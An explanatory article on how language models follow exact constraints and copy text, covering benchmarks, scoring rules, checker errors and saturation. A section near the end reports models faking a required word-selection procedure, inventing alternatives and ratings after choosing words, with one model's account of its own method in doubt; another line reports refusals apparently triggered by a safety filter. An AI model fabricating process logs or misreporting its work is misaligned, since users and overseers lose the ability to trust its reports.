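# How well language models follow exact constraints on generated text, and how fast the benchmarks saturate

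## What an exact constraint is and how an answer is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts also set rules for the form of the text, such as a word limit or a banned letter. A rule is an exact constraint if any text either meets it or breaks it, and nobody has to judge quality to tell which. Researchers build tests from these rules because a short program, called a checker, can score the answers.

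Take a prompt that asks for instructions on baking bread and adds three constraints: write exactly three sentences, do not use the letter "z", and end with the sentence "Let it cool before you cut it." Suppose a model answers:

> Mix flour, water, salt and yeast into a dough and leave it to rise. Drizzle a little oil over the loaf and bake it until the crust is brown. Let it cool before you cut it.

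The answer has three sentences and the right ending, but "drizzle" breaks the rule about the letter. Instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual constraints met, is two out of three. Prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts with every constraint met, is zero, because the answer to the only prompt breaks a rule. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced both terms, along with a widely used test called IFEval.

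Instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy can differ widely over a whole test. Each constraint scores 1 if it is met and 0 if it is broken. Instruction-level accuracy is the average of these scores. Prompt-level accuracy multiplies the scores within each prompt, so one broken constraint gives the whole prompt a 0, and then averages the products. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet three constraints together about 73% of the time and eight together about 43%. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, treats prompt-level accuracy as the score that matters in practice, since all the constraints must hold at once. Instruction-level accuracy is better for finding out which constraints cause the failures.

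Neither score gives credit for coming close. Vasileva also measures how close an answer is to the target. A 48-word answer scores about 0.96 on this measure when the target is 50 words, but it still fails the constraint.

### Strict and loose accuracy

Chat assistants often open with a pleasantry. If the line "Sure, here it is." appears above the bread recipe, the text has four sentences, so it also breaks the constraint. A person would skip the extra line, but a program that expects exactly three sentences might fail on it.

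Zhou and colleagues deal with this by computing each accuracy twice. Strict accuracy checks only the original output, while loose accuracy also checks cleaned-up versions of it. The clean-up steps are removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line in case the model signed off with something like "Hope it helps." Applying these steps singly, in pairs and all together gives eight versions, including the original. If the prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the words about the cake in bold, the asterisks make a naive comparison fail an answer that any reader would accept.

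A constraint passes the loose check if any version of the answer meets it. *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, uses the same rule. The bread recipe shows an odd consequence of this rule. In the table, the corrected answer replaces "drizzle" with "brush", and the recipe is a single line.

| Answer | Strict: constraints met | Strict: prompt passes | Loose: constraints met | Loose: prompt passes |
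|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drizzle", no opening line | 2 of 3 | no | 2 of 3 | no |
| "Brush", no opening line | 3 of 3 | yes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| "Brush", with "Sure, here it is." | 2 of 3 | no | 3 of 3 | yes |
| "Drizzle", with "Sure, here it is." | 1 of 3 | no | 3 of 3 | yes |

The third row is the case that loose scoring exists for. The last row is a mistake. Without its first line, that answer has three sentences. Without its last line, nothing remains except "Sure, here it is.", which contains no "z". The untouched text has the right ending. Each constraint passes on a different version, and the worst answer of the four gets full marks. (In the first two rows, deleting a line leaves no text at all, and a sensible checker ignores an empty text.)

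Zhou and colleagues offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one because loose scoring can produce false passes, such as when an answer meets a word-count rule only after its first line is removed. A score that isn't labeled strict or loose is hard to compare with other scores.

### What a checker can judge

This scoring does not measure whether an answer would produce good bread. For example, "Hello. Hello. Let it cool before you cut it." meets all three constraints.

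Tone and usefulness need a judge. So does an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", which Zhou and colleagues give as a case where the standard is unclear. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call the two kinds hard and soft constraints. They send the hard ones to code and the soft ones to a second language model that acts as judge. (Their vocabulary holds a trap: they use "instruction-level accuracy" for the share of prompts with every constraint met, the reverse of the usage in IFEval.)

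Human judges are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree. A model used as a judge is only as reliable as its reading of the text. Vasileva points out that using a model to check an answer against many constraints at once is circular, because the test is meant to measure how well models handle that same task. A fixed program costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same result for the same text, so anyone can repeat the measurement.

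Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a later test, IFBench, on the same principle as IFEval. They concede that many of the constraints people write in real conversations have no easily checkable answer, and that the checkable ones can look contrived. A constraint on form can also conflict with the content. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, though a cook would want "mascarpone" in both the ingredients and the method. An answer can score well there by giving a worse recipe, so a high score on exact constraints is evidence of control over form but only weak evidence of helpfulness.

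Still, Pyatkin and colleagues note that users add constraints to their prompts on their own to get more useful answers. Software tolerates fewer errors than users do. A program that reads JSON, a standard text format for data, will usually reject a whole file over one missing bracket, even if the contents are good.

### The families of constraint

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and IFBench adds 58 more. The two benchmarks group them differently, but most fall into five families. The examples below come from those two lists.

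| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat the request word for word before answering it; copy the words from one given position to another |
| Counting | Use at most a given number of words; write exactly so many bullet points; make each sentence longer than the last by a set number of words |
| Spelling | Use a given letter a set number of times; start each word with the next letter of the alphabet; use only words whose length is a prime number |
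| Format | Put the entire output in JSON; write in lowercase only; put each word on a new line |
| Required or forbidden words | Include certain keywords; avoid others; finish with an exact phrase |

The families of constraints overlap. A rule that the letter "e" must appear six times concerns both spelling and counting. Prompts can also combine constraints from different families, and the combination can be much harder to satisfy than each constraint alone. One sample prompt from Vasileva asks for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" in it. The ban on "e" means the essay cannot use the words "renewable" or "energy".

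Copying has its own score, exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every character agrees with the target. A forty-character password with one wrong character scores zero. This strictness suits the intended uses, where a single wrong character can stop code from running or change what a legal clause means. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions API keys, the secret strings a program uses to identify itself to another program, and legal clauses that a model must reproduce without paraphrase. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs, which has to copy settings from a configuration file into its calls.

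In all these cases, the prompt contains the text to copy, so an error is a transcription error. Wen and colleagues define the task as reproducing an input string as output, perhaps with small changes to fit a required format. Asking a model for the first page of a famous novel may also produce a word-for-word copy, but the model has to recall the text from its training. A failure may only mean that the model never stored the page, and researchers who study this kind of recall often treat successful recall as a risk.

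### Writing one token at a time

Vasileva also distinguishes constraints that a single decision can satisfy from those that need tracking throughout the text. A rule requiring a particular word is met once that word appears, while a rule setting an exact word count can't be met until the text ends. The difference matters because most language models write one token at a time.

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diffusion Language Models* that this procedure commits the model to its decisions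 in sequence. The model cannot change a token it has already emitted. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) compare it to a typewriter in *DiffusionGemma*.

In the bread recipe example, the ban on "z" suits a model that writes one token at a time, because it can avoid tokens containing the letter at each step without planning ahead. The other two rules require planning. The prompt fixes the third sentence, so the recipe must be complete by the end of the second. If the model reaches that point without mentioning the oven, it can't go back and add it. A limit of exactly forty words is harder, because the problem may not show until word thirty-eight, in the middle of a clause.

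Sampling texts of an exact length with the probabilities the model implies requires knowing, at each step, how likely the unfinished text is to end at the right place. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no fast general method for computing these probabilities exists unless one also exists for counting the solutions of a logical formula, a notoriously hard problem.

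The proof uses a formula with *m* variables, each true or false, and a model that begins by writing *m* random bits, one guess per variable. The model stops there if the guesses make the formula true, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability of getting the shorter text is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute that probability could count the solutions.

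Pachet and Roy connect this result with familiar near misses, such as a line of verse that is one syllable too long. The theorem supports that connection only loosely, because it covers the worst case and requires exactly the right probabilities, whereas a user who wants forty words about bread will accept any of a vast number of paragraphs. Pachet and Roy themselves say that models can satisfy such rules and that methods outside the model help. One such method, constrained decoding, restricts the tokens a model may emit so that the output must fit a given form.

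A model that writes in order can still plan ahead. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit", the word that would end it. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 other models. Planning one rhyme word is simpler than keeping a running count of forty words, but it shows that a model can steer towards a fixed ending.

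Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, where they can draft, count and start again. Tests that allow this usually separate the answer from the reasoning. Vasileva, for instance, asks for the answer between two markers and scores only that text. Reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may produce before its answer, is therefore one of the conditions of a test, and a score is less informative when the reasoning effort is unknown.

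DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google, is one of a few models that don't write token by token. It starts with a block of 256 placeholder tokens and refines the whole block over several passes, so it can correct an early word to fit a later one. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag still recommend Google's standard token-by-token model where quality matters most.

### Contamination and saturation

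A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and its scores can lose their meaning through contamination or saturation. Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's items or close variants of them, which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) says include paraphrases and translations. Saturation occurs when the best models score near the benchmark's ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation this way and also turns the definition into a numerical index. It uses "stagnation" for benchmarks on which the best models are just as hard to tell apart but may still be well short of the ceiling. For example, five top models that all score about 98% suggest saturation, while five that all score about 45% suggest stagnation.

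## How the test sets are built and what their checkers miss

IFEval came out in November 2023 with 541 prompts, each carrying one to three constraints from its 25 types. Zhou and colleagues point out two problems with building such a set by appending random constraints to a request like "write an essay". The constraints can contradict each other, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than twenty words. And if every prompt words a constraint the same way, a high score may only show that a model can handle that wording.

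Zhou and colleagues therefore used the random combinations only as a starting point. They gave a language model a few examples and had it identify illogical prompts for removal, then rephrase the rest. They checked and edited the results by hand, one at a time.

Many of the finished prompts have few constraints, or weak ones. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an average of 1.54 constraints per IFEval prompt, and some of those are very easy to meet. For example, one prompt sets a limit of fewer than 487 words for saying who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and the sample answer is about a dozen words long.

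By July 2025 even very small models scored above 80% on IFEval, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that many of them had learned its 25 constraint types rather than the general skill. Their own benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, some based on constraints that users said they had tried. The types fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. Each of the 300 prompts adds one or two of these constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To guard against contamination, Pyatkin and colleagues used only requests left out of WildChat's public release. Human annotators then confirmed that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

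IFBench has single-turn and multi-turn versions. In the single-turn version, the model receives the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn version, it receives a request, an answer to it, and a second message asking for a rewrite that meets the constraint. The model then only has to change the form of the existing answer, not write new content.

One IFBench constraint asks for two declarative sentences to every interrogative one. A simple checker for it might look like this:

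```
function meets_ratio(answer):
    sentences  = split answer after every ".", "!" or "?"
    statements = number of sentences ending in "."
    questions  = number of sentences ending in "?"
    return questions > 0 and statements == 2 * questions
```

The function involves no grammar. Any sentence that ends in a period counts as declarative, including "Close the door."

### Tests with many constraints

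Purpura and colleagues built MOSAIC to test how models handle up to twenty constraints in one prompt. Each of its 4,000 prompts combines one of four business writing tasks, such as a marketing email, with one of eight products and between one and twenty of 21 constraint types. The set spreads each type evenly across constraint lists of different lengths and, as far as possible, across positions in the list, so that a hard constraint doesn't always come last.

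Compliance varied widely by constraint. All seven models kept their sentences under 25 words almost every time. When the prompt asked for the body as a list with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42% and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 7%. An average over all constraints would hide these differences. The Llama models met early constraints more often, whereas Claude and Gemini did better on later ones. But Vasileva shuffled the order of constraints in a test of 15 other models and found that position had almost no effect, so it would be rash to base a prompt-writing rule on these results.

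MOSAIC's scoring is also more lenient than it looks. Its checkers score each constraint from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counts as a pass. Its "prompt accuracy" is the share of a prompt's constraints that the response meets, so it doesn't measure how often a response meets all of them.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests many more instructions at once, but with much less variety. In its test, IFScale, models write a business report that must include up to 500 given keywords. The best of 20 models included 68% of the keywords when given all 500. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, re-ran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500, so Arize raised the number into the thousands. At 5,000 keywords, GPT-5.5 included 99% and Claude Opus 4.7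 about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000.

At those lengths, Claude often refused, apparently because chance combinations of words triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote no report. These failures had little to do with losing track.

With 99% of 5,000 instructions met, GPT-5.5 still leaves out about fifty of the requested words, so its answer fails at prompt level, where every instruction must be met. Including a word is also among the easiest constraints to meet. On Vasileva's test, which mixes 36 constraint types, GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 15 models, but it met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven of them.

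### Constraints on part of a text

In all these tests, a constraint applies to the whole answer. Real documents often need different rules in different sections. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes LIFT-Bench, which tests whether models can follow such rules. Most of its 784 tasks give a topic and an outline and attach constraints to single sections. In one, the history section of an article on the ice hockey world championships must be in German and contain the English word "tournament" at least three times. The checker tests each constraint only against its own section. For comparison, some tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole text.

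The score is a weighted share of constraints met. These are the averages for six of the 17 models:

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models do worse on the whole-text tasks, even though those have far fewer constraints, and Goldstein and colleagues conclude that whole-text constraints are harder. The last row gives some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, does better on the whole-text tasks and ties with GPT-5.5. Either the strong models share some tendency that lowers their scores on these tasks, or something is wrong with the tasks or their scoring.

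The results for single sections are easier to interpret. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints in a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Kimi K3's and Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the section barely changed, while GPT-5 nano's fell by about 5.5% with each increase in the number of constraints elsewhere.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads constraints over a conversation. It takes most of IFBench's constraint types and states one to three of them at different points in exchanges of four to ten user turns. The final answer must meet every stated constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, meeting all the constraints on 48.4% of the tasks. Difficulty depended on the number of constraints. Forgetting does not seem to explain the failures, since models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and longer conversations were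 no harder than short ones.

### The arithmetic of combined constraints

If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will meet three together about 86% of the time (0.95³) and twenty together about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To meet all twenty in 90% of its answers, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Assuming that failures are independent matters much more with twenty constraints than with three. Suppose 5% of answers fail each constraint. With three constraints, 85% of answers pass all three if the failures never coincide, and 95% pass if they always coincide. Independence gives 86%, which is within that narrow range. With twenty constraints, the range is 0% to 95%.

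In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether multiplying a model's success rates on individual constraints predicts how often it meets all of them at once. They extended IFEval to as many as ten compatible constraints per prompt and kept the underlying task the same as the number grew. When they measured the success rate for each constraint on its own, the prediction for ten constraints was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured it for each constraint alongside nine others, the error fell to 2 points.

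So multiplying pass rates is fine, but the 95% measured on a constraint alone is too high to use, because each constraint gets harder when others are added. In a companion test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules requires a license notice, and long lines in that notice could account for much of the drop.

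Vasileva's measurements also support near-independence. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means that two constraints fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. Constraints that did fail together usually depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also had models select items from generated pictures under several constraints, and the correlation was 0.89. A model that misperceives the scene gets nearly everything wrong at once, so multiplying the success rates for individual constraints would give a badly misleading estimate of how often it meets them all.

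Constraints can also conflict with each other. In MOSAIC, most models were less likely to meet a target for easy reading when they included the required keywords, because the keywords tend to be longer and rarer. Qwen3 8B had trouble outputting JSON while also following a rule to begin with a special marker. A marker before the opening bracket makes the JSON invalid.

Averages over several models can also mislead. With eight constraints, Vasileva's 15 models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, although 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. This gap can arise even if failures are independent within each model. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average is 50%, which would predict that all eight constraints hold 0.4% of the time. But the first model meets all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never, so the actual average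 is about 22%. Multiplying per-constraint rates works only for one model at a time, and preferably for constraints of similar difficulty.

### Keeping the constraints compatible

A test with many constraints needs combinations that some text can satisfy. Vasileva's software rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve. The remaining combinations tend to include more constraint types that are compatible with others, so the prompts with the most constraints are a little less representative than they seem.

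Xu and colleagues tried to remove impossible tasks by having a strong model write up to eight answers to each task and keeping only the tasks where at least one answer met every constraint. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter with a single answer in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, a test for models that also take images. Such filters also remove any task whose checker rejects everything. However, they can't detect a checker that is too lenient, and they discard tasks that are possible but too hard for the filtering model.

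### Ambiguous rules and wrong verdicts

Zhou and colleagues concede that very few constraints are completely verifiable, because there are always edge cases. The ratio checker above has many. For example, "Dr. Lee arrived. She sat down. Was it late?" has the required two statements and one question, but the function also splits the text after "Dr.", so it counts three statements and fails the answer. If the second sentence is removed, the answer breaks the rule, but the function counts two statements and passes it.

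Words, like sentences, have no single definition. A program that splits text at spaces counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, while one that also splits at hyphens counts four. If a prompt asks for exactly forty words, one program can pass a paragraph that the other fails. A checker that enforces a ban on the word "art" will also wrongly flag "start" unless it searches for whole words.

These conventions don't carry over to other languages. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so an English word counter would count a whole clause as one word. Xiao and colleagues wrote separate checkers for English and Chinese, and marked some constraints, such as rules about capital letters, as English-only. For Chinese, the checkers count characters, treating a run of digits as one unit, and split sentences at Chinese punctuation.

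It's hard to measure how often coded checkers are wrong. The gap between strict and loose scores gives a rough estimate for one kind of error, failing a response over bold type or an extra line. In the original IFEval run, loose scoring raised prompt-level accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for Google's PaLM 2 S. The gap doesn't capture errors that affect both scores, such as the one with "Dr." Xu and colleagues mention that a later correction to a checker affected three of their 1,245 tasks.

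Measured error rates are easier to find for model judges, and they are considerably higher. In MOSAIC, the judge agreed with two human annotators at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.94. The judge in LIFT-Bench reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human verdicts. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. When Xu and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges, a model's score shifted by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

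Harada and colleagues could compare a model judge directly with code because code could check all their constraints. On prompts with five constraints, code found that 57% of the answers met every constraint, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, put the figure at 82%. With more constraints, the figures fell to 21% and 66%. Relying on such a lenient judge would hide most of the decline that the test is meant to measure.

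A checker that works correctly can still be given the wrong text. Vasileva's program scores the entire response when the markers around the answer are missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied them only 47% of the time. Without the markers, any reasoning in the response counted as part of the answer, where it could break several constraints at once. Whether to count this against the model is a judgment call, since it did fail to follow an instruction, but not one of those being tested. Xiao and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of general ability, where a model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't extract and be scored as if it didn't know the answer.

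### Rewording the prompts

A model might pass an IFEval prompt and fail a near copy of it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens using IFEval++, which has ten related versions of each of the 541 IFEval prompts. Some versions rephrase the request, some add a harmless constraint, and some change the task or the numbers. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

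All 46 models scored lower than they had on IFEval. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt lowers its score, just as combining constraints does, even if the wording makes no difference. A model that passes each version 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so having ten chances to fail is enough to explain its drop. The versions also differ in difficulty. One changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which allows a much narrower range of lengths.

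The change in ranking is more informative because all models received the same versions. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++, so a single pass over the original prompts doesn't fully measure how consistent a model is.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length limit and varied only the number, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's scores fluctuated sharply between neighboring values. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may well be steadier. Still, a difference of a few points between two models on IFEval could be due to the particular numbers in its prompts.

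### Meeting the rule and missing the task

IFScale instructs the model to write a proper report and not just repeat the keywords. But its scoring program only searches for the keywords, so a bare list of all 500 would get full marks. Arize had a second model check the reports for coherence.

One way to make the score also reflect how well an answer does the task is to add constraints on content. LIFT-Bench does this, for example by requiring that a section explain the origins of a tournament. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that an answer with perfect formatting and no real content would score close to zero. However, a judge has to assess the content, with the error rate given above.

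Harada and colleagues avoided the judge by choosing a task that code can check. Their Python problems come with test cases, so one program can check whether a solution works and another whether it follows the style rules. Essays and recipes have no such test cases. As the researchers added rules, the share of working solutions stayed roughly level, but the share that both worked and met every rule fell.

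### A procedure leaves no trace in the text

Some instructions specify how a text is to be written, and no check on the finished text can show whether a model followed them. For example, a challenge posted online in 2026 asks a model to write a story of at least 400 words, one word at a time. At each step, the model must propose two words, rate each from 0 to 100 for how much it sounds like Robert E. Howard and again for Edgar Allan Poe, and keep the word with the higher total. It must also provide a log of every choice.

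A program can count the entries in such a log, redo the sums, confirm that the higher total won each time, and check that the winning words spell out the story. A fake log passes all of these tests if its writer starts with the story, puts a second word next to each word in it, and gives the second word lower ratings.

The challenge's author concluded that ChatGPT 5.6 was doing that. In one log, "teaspoons" scored 93 for its resemblance to Howard, who wrote about barbarians and sorcerers, while "relics" scored 43. Ratings like these are good evidence that the numbers meant little, but weaker evidence about whether the ratings or the story came first.

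A model's own report of whether it followed the instructions can't serve as the check, as a single anecdote shows. One reader had Claude Opus 5 work in batches of 25 words. In its written reasoning, the model went through every word and repeatedly wrote that the method was producing bad choices. Asked afterwards whether it had followed the instructions, it replied that it had picked the words it wanted and invented weaker alternatives to them. The reader trusted the reasoning and took the confession to be false.

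It would be more reliable to run the procedure from outside the model, with a program that prompts it for two words, requests the ratings in a separate call, does the addition itself and then requests the next pair. The program's records would prove that the ratings came before the choice, but not that a 93 for "teaspoons" reflects any judgment about Howard's style.

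## How accurately models repeat a given text

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on copying text. All five failed on a substantial share of the inputs, even though copying looks like the easiest exact constraint to meet. It is also the easiest to check, because the prompt already contains the right answer.

The test has three kinds of input. The first is a nested string built from two symbols, 0 and 1. A program starts with one random symbol, then repeatedly writes the current string twice with a random symbol in between. From 0 it might get 010, then 0100010, then a string of 15 symbols. Long passages therefore repeat exactly, but the symbols between them are unpredictable.

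The second kind is a random sequence of the letters "a" and "b", separated by spaces, where each letter has a 95% chance of being "a". For both kinds, the strings run from 128 to 4,095 symbols in five length bands, and each model copied 50 strings per band. Wen and colleagues picked symbols that are single tokens for every model, so a string of 1,000 symbols is about 1,000 tokens.

The third kind is closer to real work. The model receives 200, 300, 400 or 500 sensor readings and has to rewrite them as a Python list. There are 50 lists of each length. The readings come from simulated signals, such as a pendulum or a pulse train, and repeat in a cycle of two to ten values.

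Every model's accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. With 50 strings per length band, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still made copying errors after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it to copy strings of two symbols.

Strict scoring doesn't explain much of this. For the strings of letters, the scoring program extracts every "a" and "b" from the response and ignores everything else, including spaces. An opening line like "Sure, here it is." doesn't affect the score, because it contains neither letter. "Here is a copy" would add an "a" and make a correct answer fail, but the prompt forbids any explanation. For the lists, the program compares only the numbers, so a missing bracket doesn't matter.

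### The same risk at every token

Longer copies fail more often even if a model's accuracy per token stays the same. Suppose it gets each token wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. It then gets all *n* tokens right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, it copies a 1,000-token text without error 37% of the time and a 2,000-token text 14% of the time.

| Length in tokens | One error in 1,000 | One error in 10,000 | One error in 100,000 |
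|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 67% | 96% |

A fixed error rate of one in a thousand is enough to lower a model's accuracy from 88% to 2% over roughly the range of lengths that Wen and colleagues tested, so a steep decline doesn't by itself show that models get worse at copying as a text goes on.

The table also shows that an exact-match score can change abruptly. At 4,000 tokens, reducing the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the score from 2% to 67%, although the share of correct tokens rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the formula held, models could go from failing almost all of a benchmark of long copies to passing most of it within one generation.

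### Repetition at a fixed length

According to the formula, two strings with the same number of tokens are equally hard to copy. Wen and colleagues tested this with strings of exactly 1,000 letters, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They built each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, each "a" or "b", and then flipping each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. They made 50 strings for each combination of block length and flip probability they used.

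Flipping letters breaks up the repetition. With blocks of four, a 2% flip rate leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and a 25% rate leaves about 32%. All three models did worse as more blocks stayed intact, at every block length, although people would probably find the more repetitive string easier. One likely reason is that a model finds its place in the source by matching the last few symbols, which occur in many places in a repetitive string.

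In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings made from the 26 lowercase letters. Some strings were fully random, some consisted of blocks of one letter with an average block length of 101, and some were a single letter repeated throughout. The models copied 50 strings of each type at each of five lengths: 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 characters.

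The models copied random strings almost perfectly, though even if a model succeeded fifty times out of fifty, its true failure rate could be up to about 6%. On strings with long runs of one letter, they often stopped too early or continued past the end. The examples Guo and colleagues print all come from Qwen3.5 with reasoning turned off. Given 300 copies of "b", it wrote 79,984 characters. It cut a string of 300 "i"s short and returned nothing for another single-letter string of the same length.

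Guo and colleagues capped each answer at 20,000 tokens, and this cap probably stopped the model at 79,984 "b"s. OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, packs four "b"s into one token. If Qwen's does the same, the answer was 19,996 tokens long, just under the cap.

Qwen3.5 also returned empty answers for 43 of the 250 strings made of blocks and 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, but for none of the random ones. Repetition seems to trigger the empty answers, which could come from the model ending its answer immediately or from the service that hosts it.

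A single-letter string also shows the problem with assuming that every token carries the same risk of error. Under OpenAI's tokenizer, 300 "b"s are 75 identical tokens. Writing another one is correct at every step until the last, when the model has to stop. The whole difficulty is telling 75 identical tokens from 74 or 76. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per token, the formula predicts success 93% of the time. It also predicts that 300 random letters are harder to repeat because they take more tokens, but the results suggest the opposite.

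### How the two results fit together

Wen and colleagues' title says that frontier models "struggle to copy", but Guo and colleagues report near-perfect copies of random text. Most of the difference comes from the inputs. There are 456,976 possible sequences of four lowercase letters, so almost any four in a row occur only once in a random string of 1,000 letters. With two symbols there are only 16 such sequences, and each occurs about 60 times in a random string of that length. Wen and colleagues also deliberately added more repetition, through nesting, cycles or a 95% share of one letter.

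The evidence therefore shows that the frontier models of mid-2026 were unreliable at copying long, repetitive strings, but it doesn't support the broader claim that models can't copy 1,000 tokens. Such strings occur in practice, for instance in sensor logs, tables with many zeros and binary data. Models can also miscopy ordinary text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues found frequent errors in passages from contracts, scientific articles and code.

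### Repeated words

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), an earlier study, tested how 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, handle increasingly long inputs. In one task, the models had to reproduce a series of repeated words, and their performance fell as the series grew. The Decoder points out that Chroma sells a database for supplying models with outside information, so the company benefits if long prompts look unreliable.

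According to Greyling's *LLM Context Rot*, the score in this task is an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the answer into the target, adjusted for length. One missing word in a thousand barely changes the score. It therefore can't be compared directly with exact match, and the number of exact copies may fall sharply while edit distance rises only slightly.

The text was a series of repeated words with one different word, and Greyling writes that models reproduced the different word more accurately when it came near the start. The Chinese-language notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* report that Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce random characters after 500 to 750 words, and that Qwen3-8B drifted into unrelated text after about 5,000. The notes give refusal rates of 2.89% for Claude Opus 4 and 2.55% for GPT-4.1. Greyling writes that Claude Opus started refusing at around 2,500 words,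 citing risks such as copyright.

Chroma chose simple tasks like this one to isolate the effect of length, but the later experiments cast doubt on whether this task does so. A longer series of the same word also contains more repetition, which makes copying harder even at a fixed length. The test shows that models fail on long repeated series, but measuring how much of the failure comes from length alone would require a matching series of varied words.

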